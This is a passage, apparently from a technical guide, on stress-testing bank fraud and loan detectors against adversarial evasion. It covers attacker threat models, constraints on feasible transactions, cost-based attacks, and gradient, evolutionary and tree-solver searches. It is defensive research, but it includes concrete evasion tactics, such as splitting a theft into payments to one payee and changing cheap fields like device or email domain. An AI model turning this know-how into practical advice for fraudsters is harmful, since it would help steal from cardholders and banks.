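*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) checked such assumptions against practice by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that third parties could access both the model and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires. Another type of attack, black-box evasion, doesn't require access to the model itself, and 34.6% reported that third parties had the access it needs. In 71.6% of cases, third parties had no access to training data.

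The answers about queries tended towards extremes. Third parties could submit no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and an unlimited number in another 16% or so. Just under 5% of participants reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet 8 of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed a number in that range, and only two needed fewer than 100. They conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

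The survey is only a rough guide for banks. About 13 participants (4.8%) were from finance and insurance. These results concern third parties, so they don't cover insiders. A quarter of participants left at least one of the access questions blank. The percentages include these people, so the shares among those who answered are somewhat higher.

Payments also don't fit the categories neatly, since anyone with a card can submit a payment but usually gets no score back. By query count, though, most card thieves probably belong in the group with fewer than 100 queries. Someone with 30 stolen cards who can try each one three times has 90 queries. A test that allows 10,000 queries therefore needs a reason, such as an attacker with thousands of cards.

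### What the attacker can change

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as three groups of features:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The attacker controls the features in x_c, which include the amount. The attacker knows the features in x_k, such as the card number, but can't change them. The attacker doesn't know the features in x_u, such as the history of payments on the card. Some unknown features may be unrelated to the cardholder, such as the recent number of frauds at a shop's payment terminal, which customers and fraudsters can't normally see.

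In the toy detector, a fraudster who has only the card can control A but does not know M, which is a limit even if they know every weight. Suppose the fraudster tries €600 with a new payee, as the second payment of the day. The payment passes if the account's average is €200 but raises an alert if it is €100, and the threshold is about €176. Without H, the fraudster has to choose an amount that works for most cards and accept losing the others.

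Lunghi and colleagues used simulated card payments to measure how an attack's success depends on which features the attacker controls. In their simple mimicry attack, the attacker draws the controllable features from the pattern of genuine payments. Against a random forest, the best version of this attack succeeded 86% of the time when the attacker could set every feature, but only 26% when the attacker could not set the customer's or the terminal's aggregated features. The forest already missed about 18% of unaltered frauds, so in the restricted case the mimicry added little. These figures are for one simple attack, and another that learned from approvals and declines did much better against a neural network under the same restrictions.

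Many published tests are vague about which features the attacker controls, and how. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) treats dates of birth and account ages as fixed and lists transaction frequency among the features that attackers can often change. But a fraudster can only add payments, not erase the cardholder's, so lowering a 24-hour count requires waiting, and the bank may block the card in the meantime. It therefore helps to record which direction the attacker can move each feature and how long that takes.

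*Foe for Fraud* (2025) attacked a model by changing anonymised inputs, each of which mixes several original fields through principal component analysis. In one successful example, these inputs moved by about 2.2 each, while the time and amount, the two fields a payer most obviously controls, hardly changed. The example shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs, but it doesn't show what payment a fraudster would have to make, or whether such a payment exists.

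### Why attacks on images are a poor guide

Someone attacking an image classifier can submit many altered copies of a picture and study the answers before choosing which copy to use. Failed trials have almost no consequences. In card fraud, as Lunghi and colleagues stress, the bank evaluates every payment, so each query is also an attempt at fraud. The fraudster makes money if the payment goes through but may lose the card if it doesn't. They therefore have to divide a limited stock of cards between learning about the detector and profiting from what they have learned.

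Delay makes learning harder for fraudsters, because if they make several payments before a block, they can't be sure which one caused it. But it also gives them more time to steal. One fraud pattern that Carminati and colleagues simulated splits €10,000 into 24 payments over a day, so all 24 would go through if investigators needed a day to respond.

Researchers often assume that attackers work too fast for changes in the model to matter. Lunghi and colleagues doubted this in 2023, partly because automatic checks limit how often a fraudster can use each card. An attacker with unlimited cards could avoid most of these problems by using each card only once. They said it was an open question how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat.

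Such conditions can change which attack works best. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) compared existing attacks under the constraints of card fraud, and a naive attack that submitted random samples outperformed all of them. If a detector withstands a famous attack from image research, the attack may have been poorly suited to payments. Random sampling is easy to run, so a tester can include it as a baseline.

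### Whether the fraud has to look normal to a person

Lunghi and colleagues argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that a fraud, unlike an altered image, doesn't need to look normal to a person, because investigators see only a few suspicious transactions.

Cartella and colleagues at Sony took the opposite view. Because fraud systems often include human checks, they wanted their altered transactions to pass those as well. They measured the distance between the original and the altered transaction with a custom formula that gives more weight to fields that investigators tend to check, so the attack is more likely to change fields that people rarely read. Compared with standard methods, it altered up to 64% fewer of the commonly checked fields, but this figure doesn't measure how many investigators would have missed the fraud.

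Both views can be right, because the fraudster's chance of success has two parts:

P(success) = P(no alert) + P(alert) × P(investigator clears it)

If 20% of altered frauds raise an alert and investigators wrongly clear a quarter of those, looking normal raises the attacker's success rate by at most 5 percentage points. The gain is probably smaller for card payments, because an investigator can phone the cardholder instead of relying on how the payment looks. Where staff read most cases and decide from the record alone, as they might with loan applications, looking normal could matter more than avoiding an alert. Cartella and colleagues used loan data, so their assumption was more reasonable than it would be for card payments.

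### How real fraudsters behave

Payment records offer some evidence of what fraudsters know. Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025) presents what he describes as the first quantitative model of fraudsters in fraud detection research. Using real industrial data, he modelled their actions as a function of the information they might have, such as details of the stolen card and of earlier payments made with it. He concluded that they know little about the cards they steal. He and his colleagues add in *FRAUD-RLA* that most fraudsters seem uninfluenced by the cardholder's behaviour before their first fraud on a new card.

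Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after that first fraud. They treated the frauds on one card as a sequence and predicted later ones from earlier ones. They then used the predictions to create artificial frauds as extra training examples for a detector. On data from the payment firm Worldline, detectors trained this way performed competitively with those using traditional methods. This is only weak evidence that fraudsters follow a predictable course, because the traditional methods did about as well without modeling the order of frauds.

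The records also don't show whether fraudsters lacked the cardholder's history or had it and didn't use it. They leave out frauds that nobody identified, which may include the best imitations of cardholders. The findings are still a good reason to start with an attacker who ignores the card's history, as long as the bank also tests one who uses it.

### Three attackers, filled in

The table below applies these headings to three attackers. The outsider knows less than any of Carminati and colleagues' four attacker types, all of whom have at least a month of the victim's history. The holder of compromised accounts resembles their black-box attacker if the holder also has a dataset, and the insider resembles their white-box attacker.

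| | Outsider with stolen cards | Holder of compromised accounts | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Most money from a small stock of cards before the bank blocks them | Most money from each account before the bank or customer reacts | The same, through accomplices who make the payments |
| Training data (D) | None | None, or an old set from this or another bank | Some or all |
| Features (X) | Guesses from published research | Guesses from published research | Full list |
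| Algorithm and parameters (f, w) | None | None | Full, until the next retraining |
| Victim's history (H) | None | At least a month, and the balance | Possibly many accounts |
| Rules and alert budget | None | None | Some or all |
| Control | Amount, time, shop, some device details | Amount and time; payee only among accounts that pass the money on | Only what the accomplices control |
| Feedback | Approval or decline, perhaps a block later | The same, plus a view of the account | Scores and alerts |
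| Limit on attempts | A few per card | A few per account | None on a copy of the model; a few real payments |
| Who might notice | Cardholder; investigators after an alert | Customer; investigators after an alert | The same, plus the bank's internal auditors |

In the insider's column, the attacker can read the bank's systems but not alter them. An employee who could write false values directly into the feature database would avoid most of the limits on control. Carminati and colleagues analysed that case separately. Access controls and audit logs would address it better than a more robust model would.

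A tester should replace the words in the table with numbers wherever possible, especially in the row on attempts. Some of these numbers can come from the bank's records. Analysts can group confirmed frauds by device or payee to estimate how many cards one fraudster holds, then count the attempts on each card before the block. Both counts may be too low, so it makes sense to also run the test at several times the observed figure.

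## Stating which transactions are possible and what they cost

A threat model lists the fields that an attacker controls, but most attack programs change the detector's inputs, which are often not the same as those fields. For the €1,000 payment that the toy detector flags, a program that edits inputs one at a time might cut A/M, the ratio of the payment to the account's 30-day mean, from 5 to 1.7 and leave the other inputs unchanged. Then z = −6 + 2 + 0.85 + 1.6 + 1.5 = −0.05, and the payment passes. But if A is still €1,000, a ratio of 1.7 requires a mean of about €588, and this account's mean is €200.

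The fraudster could raise the account's mean payment only by making more payments. If the account has made 20 payments in the past 30 days, a single extra payment would have to be about €8,350 to raise the mean to €588, and the detector would flag it immediately. This fraudster therefore cannot use the weakness that the program found in the model.

Carminati and colleagues found the same problem with bank transfers. Standard attacks alter the aggregated record, so the attacker must then find a raw transfer that would produce it. Often none exists, because the attack has given linked features conflicting values. They also measured how well such attacks would work for an insider who could write altered records directly into the bank's system. With a simple gradient attack, 99.3% of the altered frauds fooled the neural network that supplied the gradients, but only 16.1% fooled a random forest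 trained on the same data. Even this took large changes to the aggregated features, so neither figure is an estimate of what an outsider could do.

### Rules that a real record obeys

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers and sorts the rules for a feasible record into three groups: which fields can change, which values each field can take, and how fields depend on one another. For payments, dependence on the account's past is worth treating separately because it is much harder to check.

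Range limits are the easiest to enforce. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a transaction can't have a negative amount. Similarly, a count of payments must be a whole number. An attack program can clip or round any value that breaks such a rule.

Categorical fields need more care because they are usually one-hot encoded, which gives each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. An attack must keep exactly one 1 among each field's columns. If it treats them as ordinary numbers, it will produce fractions, such as a card that is partly one brand and partly another. In IEEE-CIS, this rule covers fields such as the product code and the card's brand.

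Some fields are fixed because nobody can change them, such as a date of birth, and others because the institution holds them, such as a credit bureau's record of a borrower. In payments, which fields are fixed can depend on the attacker. Someone with one stolen card can't change the country where it was issued, but someone with a hundred can pick a card from another country.

Arithmetic relations are clearest in loan data. Zeng and colleagues include a loan dataset from Lending Club, an online lender, in which the monthly instalment has to satisfy

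instalment = L·r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

The amount of a loan, its monthly interest rate and the number of months determine the monthly instalment. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of about $332. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,000, it must also lower the instalment to about $299, or a simple check will reject the application. Loan data must also satisfy inequalities. For instance, a borrower can't have more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

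Aggregated features are full of such relations. The definitions that Carminati and colleagues give for their features imply several:

- The mean payment over a day equals the day's total divided by the day's count.
- The count for the past hour can't exceed the count for the past day, which can't exceed the count for the past 30 days.
- If the payee is new, the account has no earlier payments to that payee.
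- The model receives the time of day as a cosine and a sine, whose squares add up to 1. An attack that changes only one of them produces a time that isn't on the clock.

A record can satisfy all of these relations and still be impossible. If an attack sets the toy account's mean to €588 and adjusts the total to match, the figures are consistent but describe a different account. The only way to catch this is to recompute the features from the account's actual payments. Many public benchmarks don't allow this, because they treat each row as a separate case. The *creditcard* data are even less suitable, because most of their fields are anonymised mixtures of the originals, and Zeng and colleagues define no business rules for that dataset.

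If nobody has written down the rules for which transactions are possible, software can look for them in the data, as an attack called CaFA does. For a bank, the code that computes its features is a better source.

### Enforcing the rules during an attack

The lazy way to handle feasibility is to run an ordinary attack and throw away the invalid records at the end. This measures how often a careless attacker gets lucky, and it can make a weak detector look safe. Zeng and colleagues instead build the rules into each step of the attack:

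v⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( Proj_ε( v⁽ᵏ⁾ + m ⊙ Δ⁽ᵏ⁾, v ) )

Here v is the original list of features, v⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list after k steps, and Δ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the next change the attack proposes. The mutability mask m has a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for the others. The symbol ⊙ multiplies m and Δ⁽ᵏ⁾ entry by entry, which sets every forbidden change to zero. Proj_ε then pulls the record back if it has moved more than ε from the original. Finally, Π corrects any rule violations, a step called projection onto the valid records.

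The repair depends on the rule. For the loan, Π overwrites the instalment with the value that the formula gives. For a one-hot block with columns u₁, u₂ and so on, it keeps the largest and clears the rest:

Π(u)ⱼ = 1 if uⱼ is the largest column, and 0 otherwise

A block of (0.6, 0.4) for Visa and Mastercard becomes (1, 0), a Visa card.

A mask is not enough by itself, as the toy detector with inputs A, A/M, c and n shows. If the mask lets both A and A/M move freely, the attack produces the impossible €1,000 payment. If it lets only A move, the ratio stays at 5 however small the payment becomes, and the tester will conclude that nothing above €200 can pass. Both results are wrong, because the true limit is about €644. The tester has to let A move and have the repair step overwrite the ratio with A/200 each time.

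Projection can also rule out changes that a fraudster could easily make. Under Zeng and colleagues' limit of 0.1 on each change, the column for the card's original brand, which starts at 1, can fall only to 0.9, while the columns for other brands can rise only to 0.1. If the formulas apply as written, the repair will restore the original brand at every step, and the attack can never change a category. A limit above 0.5 would allow category changes, but it would also let every numerical input move more than five times as far.

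### Attacks on real objects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), a paper from malware research, distinguishes the feature space from the problem space, which contains the objects themselves, such as apps, documents or, for a bank, payments. The function φ, which computes an object's features, usually has no inverse, because several objects may share the same features and many lists of features correspond to no object.

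They therefore define an attack as a series of actions on the object. For a fraud detector with score s, raw transaction x and account history h, the attacker looks for the sequence of actions T that solves this problem:

minimise s(φ(T(x), h)) over all available T, subject to T(x) satisfying Γ

T can include several steps, such as making a small payment before a large one, in which case h has to be brought up to date after each step. Γ stands for four kinds of constraint, which Pierazzi and colleagues recommend stating before designing any attack. They wrote mainly about software, but each has an equivalent in payments:

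- **Available transformations** are the actions that the attacker can take, such as adding payments to an account.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the changed object must still do its job. Malware must still do its damage, and a fraudulent payment must still send money or goods somewhere the fraudster can collect them.
- **Plausibility** is whether a person who inspects the object would accept it as genuine. For card payments this matters only if somebody looks.
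- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that routine processing must not undo the change. If a bank standardises shop names before scoring, a fraudster gains nothing from a different spelling.

Meeting these constraints tends to change features the attacker didn't intend to change. Someone who adds a component to an app must also add the code it depends on, which has its own features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as v + δ + η, where δ is the intended change and η is the change from side effects.

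Suppose the fraudster in the toy example first pays €644 to a different new payee, hoping to raise the account's mean before attempting the €1,000 payment. With 20 earlier payments, the mean rises from €200 to about €221, which lowers the €1,000 payment's score by 0.24. But the extra payment also raises c by 1, which adds 0.8 to the score, so the €1,000 payment looks more suspicious than it would have without the extra payment.

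Two theorems in the paper describe what a feature-space test can establish. According to one, a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the model. According to the other, a feature-space attack guarantees a real one if, for every permitted change to the features, the attacker has actions that produce exactly that change. Images nearly meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but payments don't because changing A also changes A/M.

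When a feature-space attack succeeds, the tester therefore still has to check whether a real transaction could produce it. A failed attack is stronger evidence, but it rules out a real attack only if the search was exhaustive and allowed every change that is possible in reality. The mask that froze the ratio at 5 excluded some possible changes, and the test would have found no evasion for any payment between €200 and €644.

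Pierazzi and colleagues also showed that an attack can respect all four kinds of constraint and still work. They took working pieces of code from harmless Android apps and inserted them into malicious ones until DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, classified the result as harmless. The attack also evaded a hardened version of DREBIN and took a few minutes per app on average, although the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

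A bank can do the equivalent by generating raw payments and running them through its own feature code before scoring them. Carminati and colleagues did this in their main experiments, and it prevents most of the problems described so far. The bank still has to decide which raw payments an attacker could make, but it doesn't have to write down every relation among hundreds of features.

### Why distance is a poor measure of cost

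Many possible changes are still not worth making. Attacks from image research usually limit the size of a change instead of its cost, and a common choice is the largest change in any one feature:

maxᵢ |v′ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that a limit meant to keep changes unnoticeable makes little sense for payments. It is unclear, for example, whether anyone would notice if an amount rose from $200 to $201, or if the payer switched from an Android phone to an iPhone.

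Distance is also a poor measure of how hard one change is compared with another. Suppose payment amounts have a standard deviation of €300 and the model's inputs are in standard deviations. With ε = 0.1, the attacker may move the amount by €30. Cutting the €1,000 payment to €640 then exceeds the limit twelvefold, although a fraudster can easily enter a smaller amount. The same limit permits a small shift in the account's mean, which the fraudster can't make directly. It also treats changing a hundred features as no harder than changing one, and removing a payment from the history as no harder than adding one.

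Researchers disagree about whether a changed record must also keep its meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but makes the person a different risk. Kireev and colleagues don't require the meaning to stay the same, because an attack that is feasible and affordable is a threat either way. The question matters little for card fraud, since a payment with a stolen card is fraud from any device. It matters more for loans, because applicants who really raise their income may be better risks, and a model that then approves them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

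### Putting a price on each change

Kireev and colleagues replace distance with money. They give each change its own price and add the prices up:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + cₘ(xₘ, xₘ′)

An attacker with a fixed budget b looks for any feasible record that passes the detector and satisfies c(x, x′) ≤ b. This resembles how researchers described evasion in 2005, before the image results drew most of them towards distances. The authors then add what the attacker earns, g(x′), and define the utility of an attack as

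u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

An attacker who cares about profit accepts a record only if its utility, the gain minus the cost of the changes, is at least some minimum p. If the changes don't affect the gain g(x), the attacker can spend up to g(x) − p on each fraud. An attacker who wants at least $50 in profit will spend up to $950 to disguise a $1,000 payment, but nothing to disguise a $40 one.

In their 2023 conference slides, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso work through a fraudulent payment of $267. To get it past the detector, the attacker switches from Visa to Mastercard for $20, uses a different email provider for $0.50 and changes the billing country for $14. These changes cost $34.50 in total, leaving the attacker $232.50. An undisguised payment of $28 could bring in at most $28. A test that reports only the evasion rate would count each payment as one success.

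Their main fraud experiment used IEEE-CIS, a dataset of about 600,000 transactions. The attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20, and gained the amount of the payment. The attack changes one field at a time, keeping the record feasible, and at each step picks the change that improves the score most per dollar. The attack works on any type of model. Against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, it succeeded more often and at lower cost than an adapted gradient attack. The median attack cost the same as the cheapest possible one, but a few cost over 100 times the minimum.

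The attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit, averaged over a logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet. A card cost $20, so attacks on the $10 budget could change only the device and email domain, which cost about 30 cents together. The 45% is probably the most useful number for a bank, because it suggests that the models relied heavily on fields that are almost free to change. Successful attacks earned about $10 to $125 on average, depending on the model.

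There are several reasons not to read these figures as forecasts of losses:

- The prices are estimates for hypothetical attackers, and the experiment treats the changeable fields as independent. In reality, a new card also has its own payment history, which would change many aggregated features.
- The attacker sees the model's score after every trial and pays nothing for it. The search algorithms need thousands of trials, and if each one used up a $20 card, no fraud of ordinary size would cover the expense. (An attacker could try most of them on a substitute model, if they had one.)
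- The undefended models were right only 75.5% of the time at best. A program that passed every payment in the full IEEE-CIS dataset would be right 96.5% of the time, so the researchers apparently used a much more balanced sample, and these are not the detectors a bank would run.
- The main experiments hold the gain constant, so the attacker never accepts a smaller payment in order to pass. Kireev and colleagues report that relaxing this made little difference, but for a thief with one card it is the most obvious move.

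The prices also matter for defence. Kireev and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacked records with their correct labels. On IEEE-CIS, training against a fixed budget worked until the attacker spent more than that budget. But training against a $30 budget lowered accuracy so much that dropping the three changeable fields would have been better, even though dropping them lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. On a dataset of home loans, training with the same budget for every application did little against profit-seeking attackers, and one version raised their profit.

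Setting the budget by what each fraud would earn worked better against profit-seeking attackers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget. This makes sense, since a model should be harder to evade where there is more to steal. The method needs a model with gradients, so it can't be applied directly to boosted trees. It also relies on the defender's guesses about the attacker's costs and aims.

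Those guesses need only give a lower bound on each price, because a system that resists attackers when their tools are cheap will also resist them when the tools are more expensive. The list should cover the information an attacker can obtain as well as the changes they can make to transactions. To see a customer's past payments, an attacker must first compromise the customer's device, which Lunghi and colleagues consider much harder than stealing or cloning a card. Researchers can also measure some of these costs by experiment. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguises frauds as normal behaviour, and used data from a large Italian bank to examine what such attacks cost and how much effort they take.

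### Counting the loss over a sequence of payments

Prices for single payments still miss the cheapest trick available to the toy fraudster, which is to split the money up. The detector passes a payment if

A < (6 − 0.8c − 1.5n) / (0.002 + 0.5/M)

With M = 200, this gives the limits found earlier for payments to new payees (middle column of the table). The last column shows what happens if the fraudster sends every payment to the same payee.

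| Payment that day | Limit if every payee is new | Limit if the payee stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Second | €644 | €644 |
| Third | €467 | €800 |
| Fourth | €289 | €622 |
| Fifth | €111 | €444 |
| Sixth | none | €267 |
| Seventh | none | €89 |
| Total | about €1,511 | about €2,867 |

The loss nearly doubles because the payee counts as new only for the first payment. After that, n falls to 0, which lowers the score of each later payment by 1.5 points, nearly twice what the extra payment adds through c. This is a side effect in Pierazzi and colleagues' sense, and this time it helps the attacker. A bank could avoid it by treating a payee as new for several days.

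Both totals assume M stays at €200, as it would if the detector updated the mean only overnight. If it updates the mean after every payment, and the account has the 20 earlier payments assumed above, the total for new payees rises from €1,511 to about €1,573, because the fraudster's own payments make larger ones look slightly more normal.

A test of single payments would put the loss at €644 at most, far below either total. A tester should therefore search for the sequence that solves

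maximise A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T, subject to s(φ(xᵢ, hᵢ)) < τ for every payment i

Here hᵢ is the account's history plus all the earlier payments in the sequence. The answer is the undetected loss, the most that a fraudster could take in the chosen period without an alert. It is an upper limit because a real fraudster doesn't know the weights and usually doesn't know M, and because the balance may run out or the customer may notice. The bank can compute it for a sample of copied accounts and report the spread, since an account with a high mean allows much larger payments than one with a low mean.

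The same search can reveal inputs that a detector is missing. The toy detector counts the day's payments but doesn't total their amounts. Two of the three feature sets that Carminati and colleagues selected include the total amount for the past day. Someone who tested the toy detector with one payment at a time would have no reason to notice the omission.

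## Testing with full access to the model

With four inputs, a tester can find the payments that pass the detector using a little arithmetic. A real detector may have hundreds of inputs, so the tester needs a program to search for payments that pass. The most powerful programs need full access to the model.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for starting with white-box attacks. They show how vulnerable a model is in the worst case, and most leading methods assume full access to the model, which makes results easier to compare. A bank can also run these attacks on its own copy of the model, where trials need only computing time. But a failed attack does not show that the model is secure, because the program may have searched badly.

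Attacks can be bounded or unbounded. A bounded attack sets a limit ε on the size of the change and searches within it for the change that makes the model most wrong. An unbounded attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the transaction. Unbounded attacks are often more useful for testing fraud detectors because they can show how much money a fraudster has to give up to avoid detection.

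### Following the gradient

The standard bounded attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj_ε( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

L is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is for a record whose true label is y, here "fraud". The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss with respect to each input. The attack uses only the sign of each slope and moves every input by a step α in the direction that increases the loss. Proj_ε keeps the record within ε of the original. Many versions start from a random point within this limit, which makes them less likely to get stuck.

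Suppose the attacker can change only the amount of the €1,000 payment, and the account's mean stays at €200. Each euro adds 0.002 to z directly and 0.5/200 = 0.0025 through the ratio A/M, so the slope is 0.0045 per euro. With steps of €100, the attack goes as follows:

| Step | Amount | z |
|---|---|---|
| Start | €1,000 | 1.60 |
| 1 | €900 | 1.15 |
| 2 | €800 | 0.70 |
| 3 | €700 | 0.25 |
| 4 | €600 | −0.20 |

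The payment passes after four steps, at €600, which is €44 below the true limit of about €644. With ε set to €300, the attack would stop at €700 and fail, which is the correct result for that ε. Ten steps of €30 would also end at €700, but then the attack would fail only because the tester stopped it too soon.

DeepFool, an unbounded attack, treats the model as linear and divides the score by the slope to estimate the change needed. Here the estimate is 1.6/0.0045, or about €356, which reaches the €644 limit in one step because the toy detector is linear in the amount. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the attack has to repeat the calculation after each step.

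The toy attack works on the raw amount and lets the ratio follow. If a program changes the model's inputs separately, it needs some other way to keep them consistent. In 2021 Thibault Simonetto and colleagues introduced CPGD, which adds the rules to the loss:

L′(x) = L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

Each rule has a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record departs further from it. For a loan, one penalty could be the gap between the stated instalment and the one the formula gives. The attack therefore has to balance fooling the model against obeying the rules, and in practice it often managed only one.

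Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, improved this method and called the result CAPGD. They made several changes:

- CAPGD starts with a step of twice ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.
- It combines three quarters of each new move with a quarter of the previous one, which gives it some momentum.
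- After every step, it repairs any input that a formula determines from the others.
- It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

They tested both attacks on five types of neural network, using loans from Lending Club. The networks had to identify loans that borrowers would fail to repay, and the attacks were designed to make those loans look safe. Before any attack, the networks caught 66% to 70% of the bad loans. CPGD didn't lower these figures, but CAPGD lowered them to between 0.2% and 55.5%, depending on the network.

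Someone testing these models with CPGD in 2021 could have wrongly concluded that the rules of loan data made evasion impossible. Both tests used the same loans and rules, and only the search method had improved.

Simonetto and colleagues also removed the new parts of their attack one at a time. Without the repair after each step, TabNet caught 30.4% of bad loans under attack, compared with 6.3% against the full version. On hospital records, the adaptive step mattered more and the repair made hardly any difference. A tester therefore can't tell in advance which refinement will matter on a new dataset.

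### Evolutionary search

MOEVA, which the same group had introduced alongside CPGD, is a genetic algorithm, like the one Demetrio and colleagues used on malware. It rates each altered record on three measures: the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, the distance from the original, and how badly the record breaks the rules. Because it needs only the model's scores, not gradients, it works on decision trees as well as neural networks.

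That flexibility takes a lot of computation. In the standard settings, MOEVA runs for 100 generations and creates 100 new records in each, so each attempt to disguise a fraud requires about 10,000 scores.

The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. Across all the datasets and networks, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where the other attacks failed, and MOEVA did so on 953. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, because CAPGD handled the easy cases in seconds.

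The results on CTU, a dataset of network traffic in which the models look for botnets, show most clearly why a test should include a search. CTU has 756 inputs and 360 rules. CAPGD failed on every record for all five networks, which alone would suggest near-perfect robustness. MOEVA then disguised every botnet record from TabNet and more than half from another network, VIME. Two of the other networks withstood both attacks.

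### Decision trees

PGD can't attack boosted trees, because their scores change in steps and give it no slope to follow. A small example shows what can replace it. Suppose a detector adds up two trees and raises an alert when the total is 0 or more:

- The first tree adds 2 if the amount is €600 or more. Below €600, it subtracts 2 if this is the only payment in 24 hours and adds 1 otherwise.
- The second tree subtracts 2 if the amount is below €300. From €300 upwards, it adds nothing if this is the only payment in 24 hours and 1 otherwise.

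Each tree has three leaves, which makes nine pairs. Three pairs are impossible. No payment can, for instance, be the only one of the day in the first tree but not in the second. The other six give these totals:

| | Below €300 | €300 to under €600 | €600 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only payment in 24 hours | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Second or later payment | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The €1,000 payment is the second of the day, so it scores 3. The fraudster can pay just under €300 now and give up €700. Or they can wait until the earlier payment is more than 24 hours old, pay just under €600 and give up €400. Waiting is better if the delay, including the risk that the bank blocks the card, costs the fraudster less than €300.

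Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) avoided this by writing the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can rule out large groups of combinations without checking them individually.

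For the two trees, let p₃₀₀ be 1 if the new amount is below €300, p₆₀₀ be 1 if it is below €600, and q be 1 if the payment is the only one in 24 hours. Otherwise each is 0. Let l₁ to l₃ mark which leaf of the first tree the payment reaches, and l₄ to l₆ do the same for the second, in the order in which their scores are −2, 1, 2 and −2, 0, 1. The program is then:

minimise 400p₆₀₀ + 300p₃₀₀ + Wq, subject to

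- p₃₀₀ ≤ p₆₀₀
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1 and l₄ + l₅ + l₆ = 1
- l₁ + l₂ = p₆₀₀ and l₄ = p₃₀₀
- l₁ ≤ q ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₅ ≤ q ≤ 1 − l₆
- −2l₁ + l₂ + 2l₃ − 2l₄ + l₆ < 0

The first line is the fraudster's cost. The fraudster gives up €400 by going below €600 and another €300 by going below €300, and W is the cost of waiting. The first constraint ensures that any amount below €300 also counts as below €600. The next three ensure that the payment reaches exactly one leaf in each tree and that these leaves match the facts about the payment. The last requires the total to be negative, so that the payment passes.

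If the solver finishes, its answer is the lowest-cost evasion that the stated rules and costs allow. If it proves that no solution exists, no attack within those rules can work. The other attacks in this section can't give this guarantee. The guarantee covers only the rules and costs the tester wrote down, so a missing action or a wrong cost can make the answer misleading.

The solver may also take too long. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input can make a set of trees give a particular answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They found the running times acceptable for the common models they tried.

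They also built a faster, approximate method that changes one input at a time and quickly recalculates how each possible change would affect the trees. They used it to generate more than 11 million altered examples for training. On the two trees above, a method like this would cut the payment to just under €300, because that is the only single change that works. It would miss the option of waiting and paying almost €600, so it would understate the possible loss by half.

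Kantchelian and colleagues found that smaller changes were enough to fool boosted trees and random forests than any other model they tested on handwritten digit recognition, including a neural network. Recognising digits is very different from detecting payment fraud, but the result shows that the lack of a gradient doesn't protect trees.

### When software has to find the rules

All of these attacks need somebody to specify which records are possible. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step for neural networks in *CaFA*. Their system looks for rules in the training data, alters a record to fool the model, and then repairs the record so that it follows those rules.

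The rules are denial constraints, each of which forbids a certain combination of facts about two records. In payment data, one might forbid two payments from having the same shop number but different shop countries. CaFA uses existing database software to find these constraints and accepts one even if up to 1% of the data violates it, since real data contain errors. It then ranks the constraints, preferring short ones with plenty of support in the data, and keeps the top 5,000.

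Ben-Tov and colleagues tested these rules on a dataset of customers whom a bank had contacted to sell its services. The 5,000 rules accepted 88.3% of genuine records that the software hadn't been given before and caught 75.1% of records that the researchers had made impossible. An older method produced 51,000 rules that accepted 99.1% of genuine records but caught only 7.9% of the impossible ones.

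Rules that reject genuine records can hide attacks that would work, while rules that accept impossible ones inflate the attack's success rate.

CaFA alters records with TabPGD, a version of PGD. TabPGD scales each step to the feature's range, rounds features that must be whole numbers, and by default limits each numerical change to one thirtieth of the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it adds up each value's gradients over all the steps so far and picks the value with the largest total, so it can switch a card from one brand to another.

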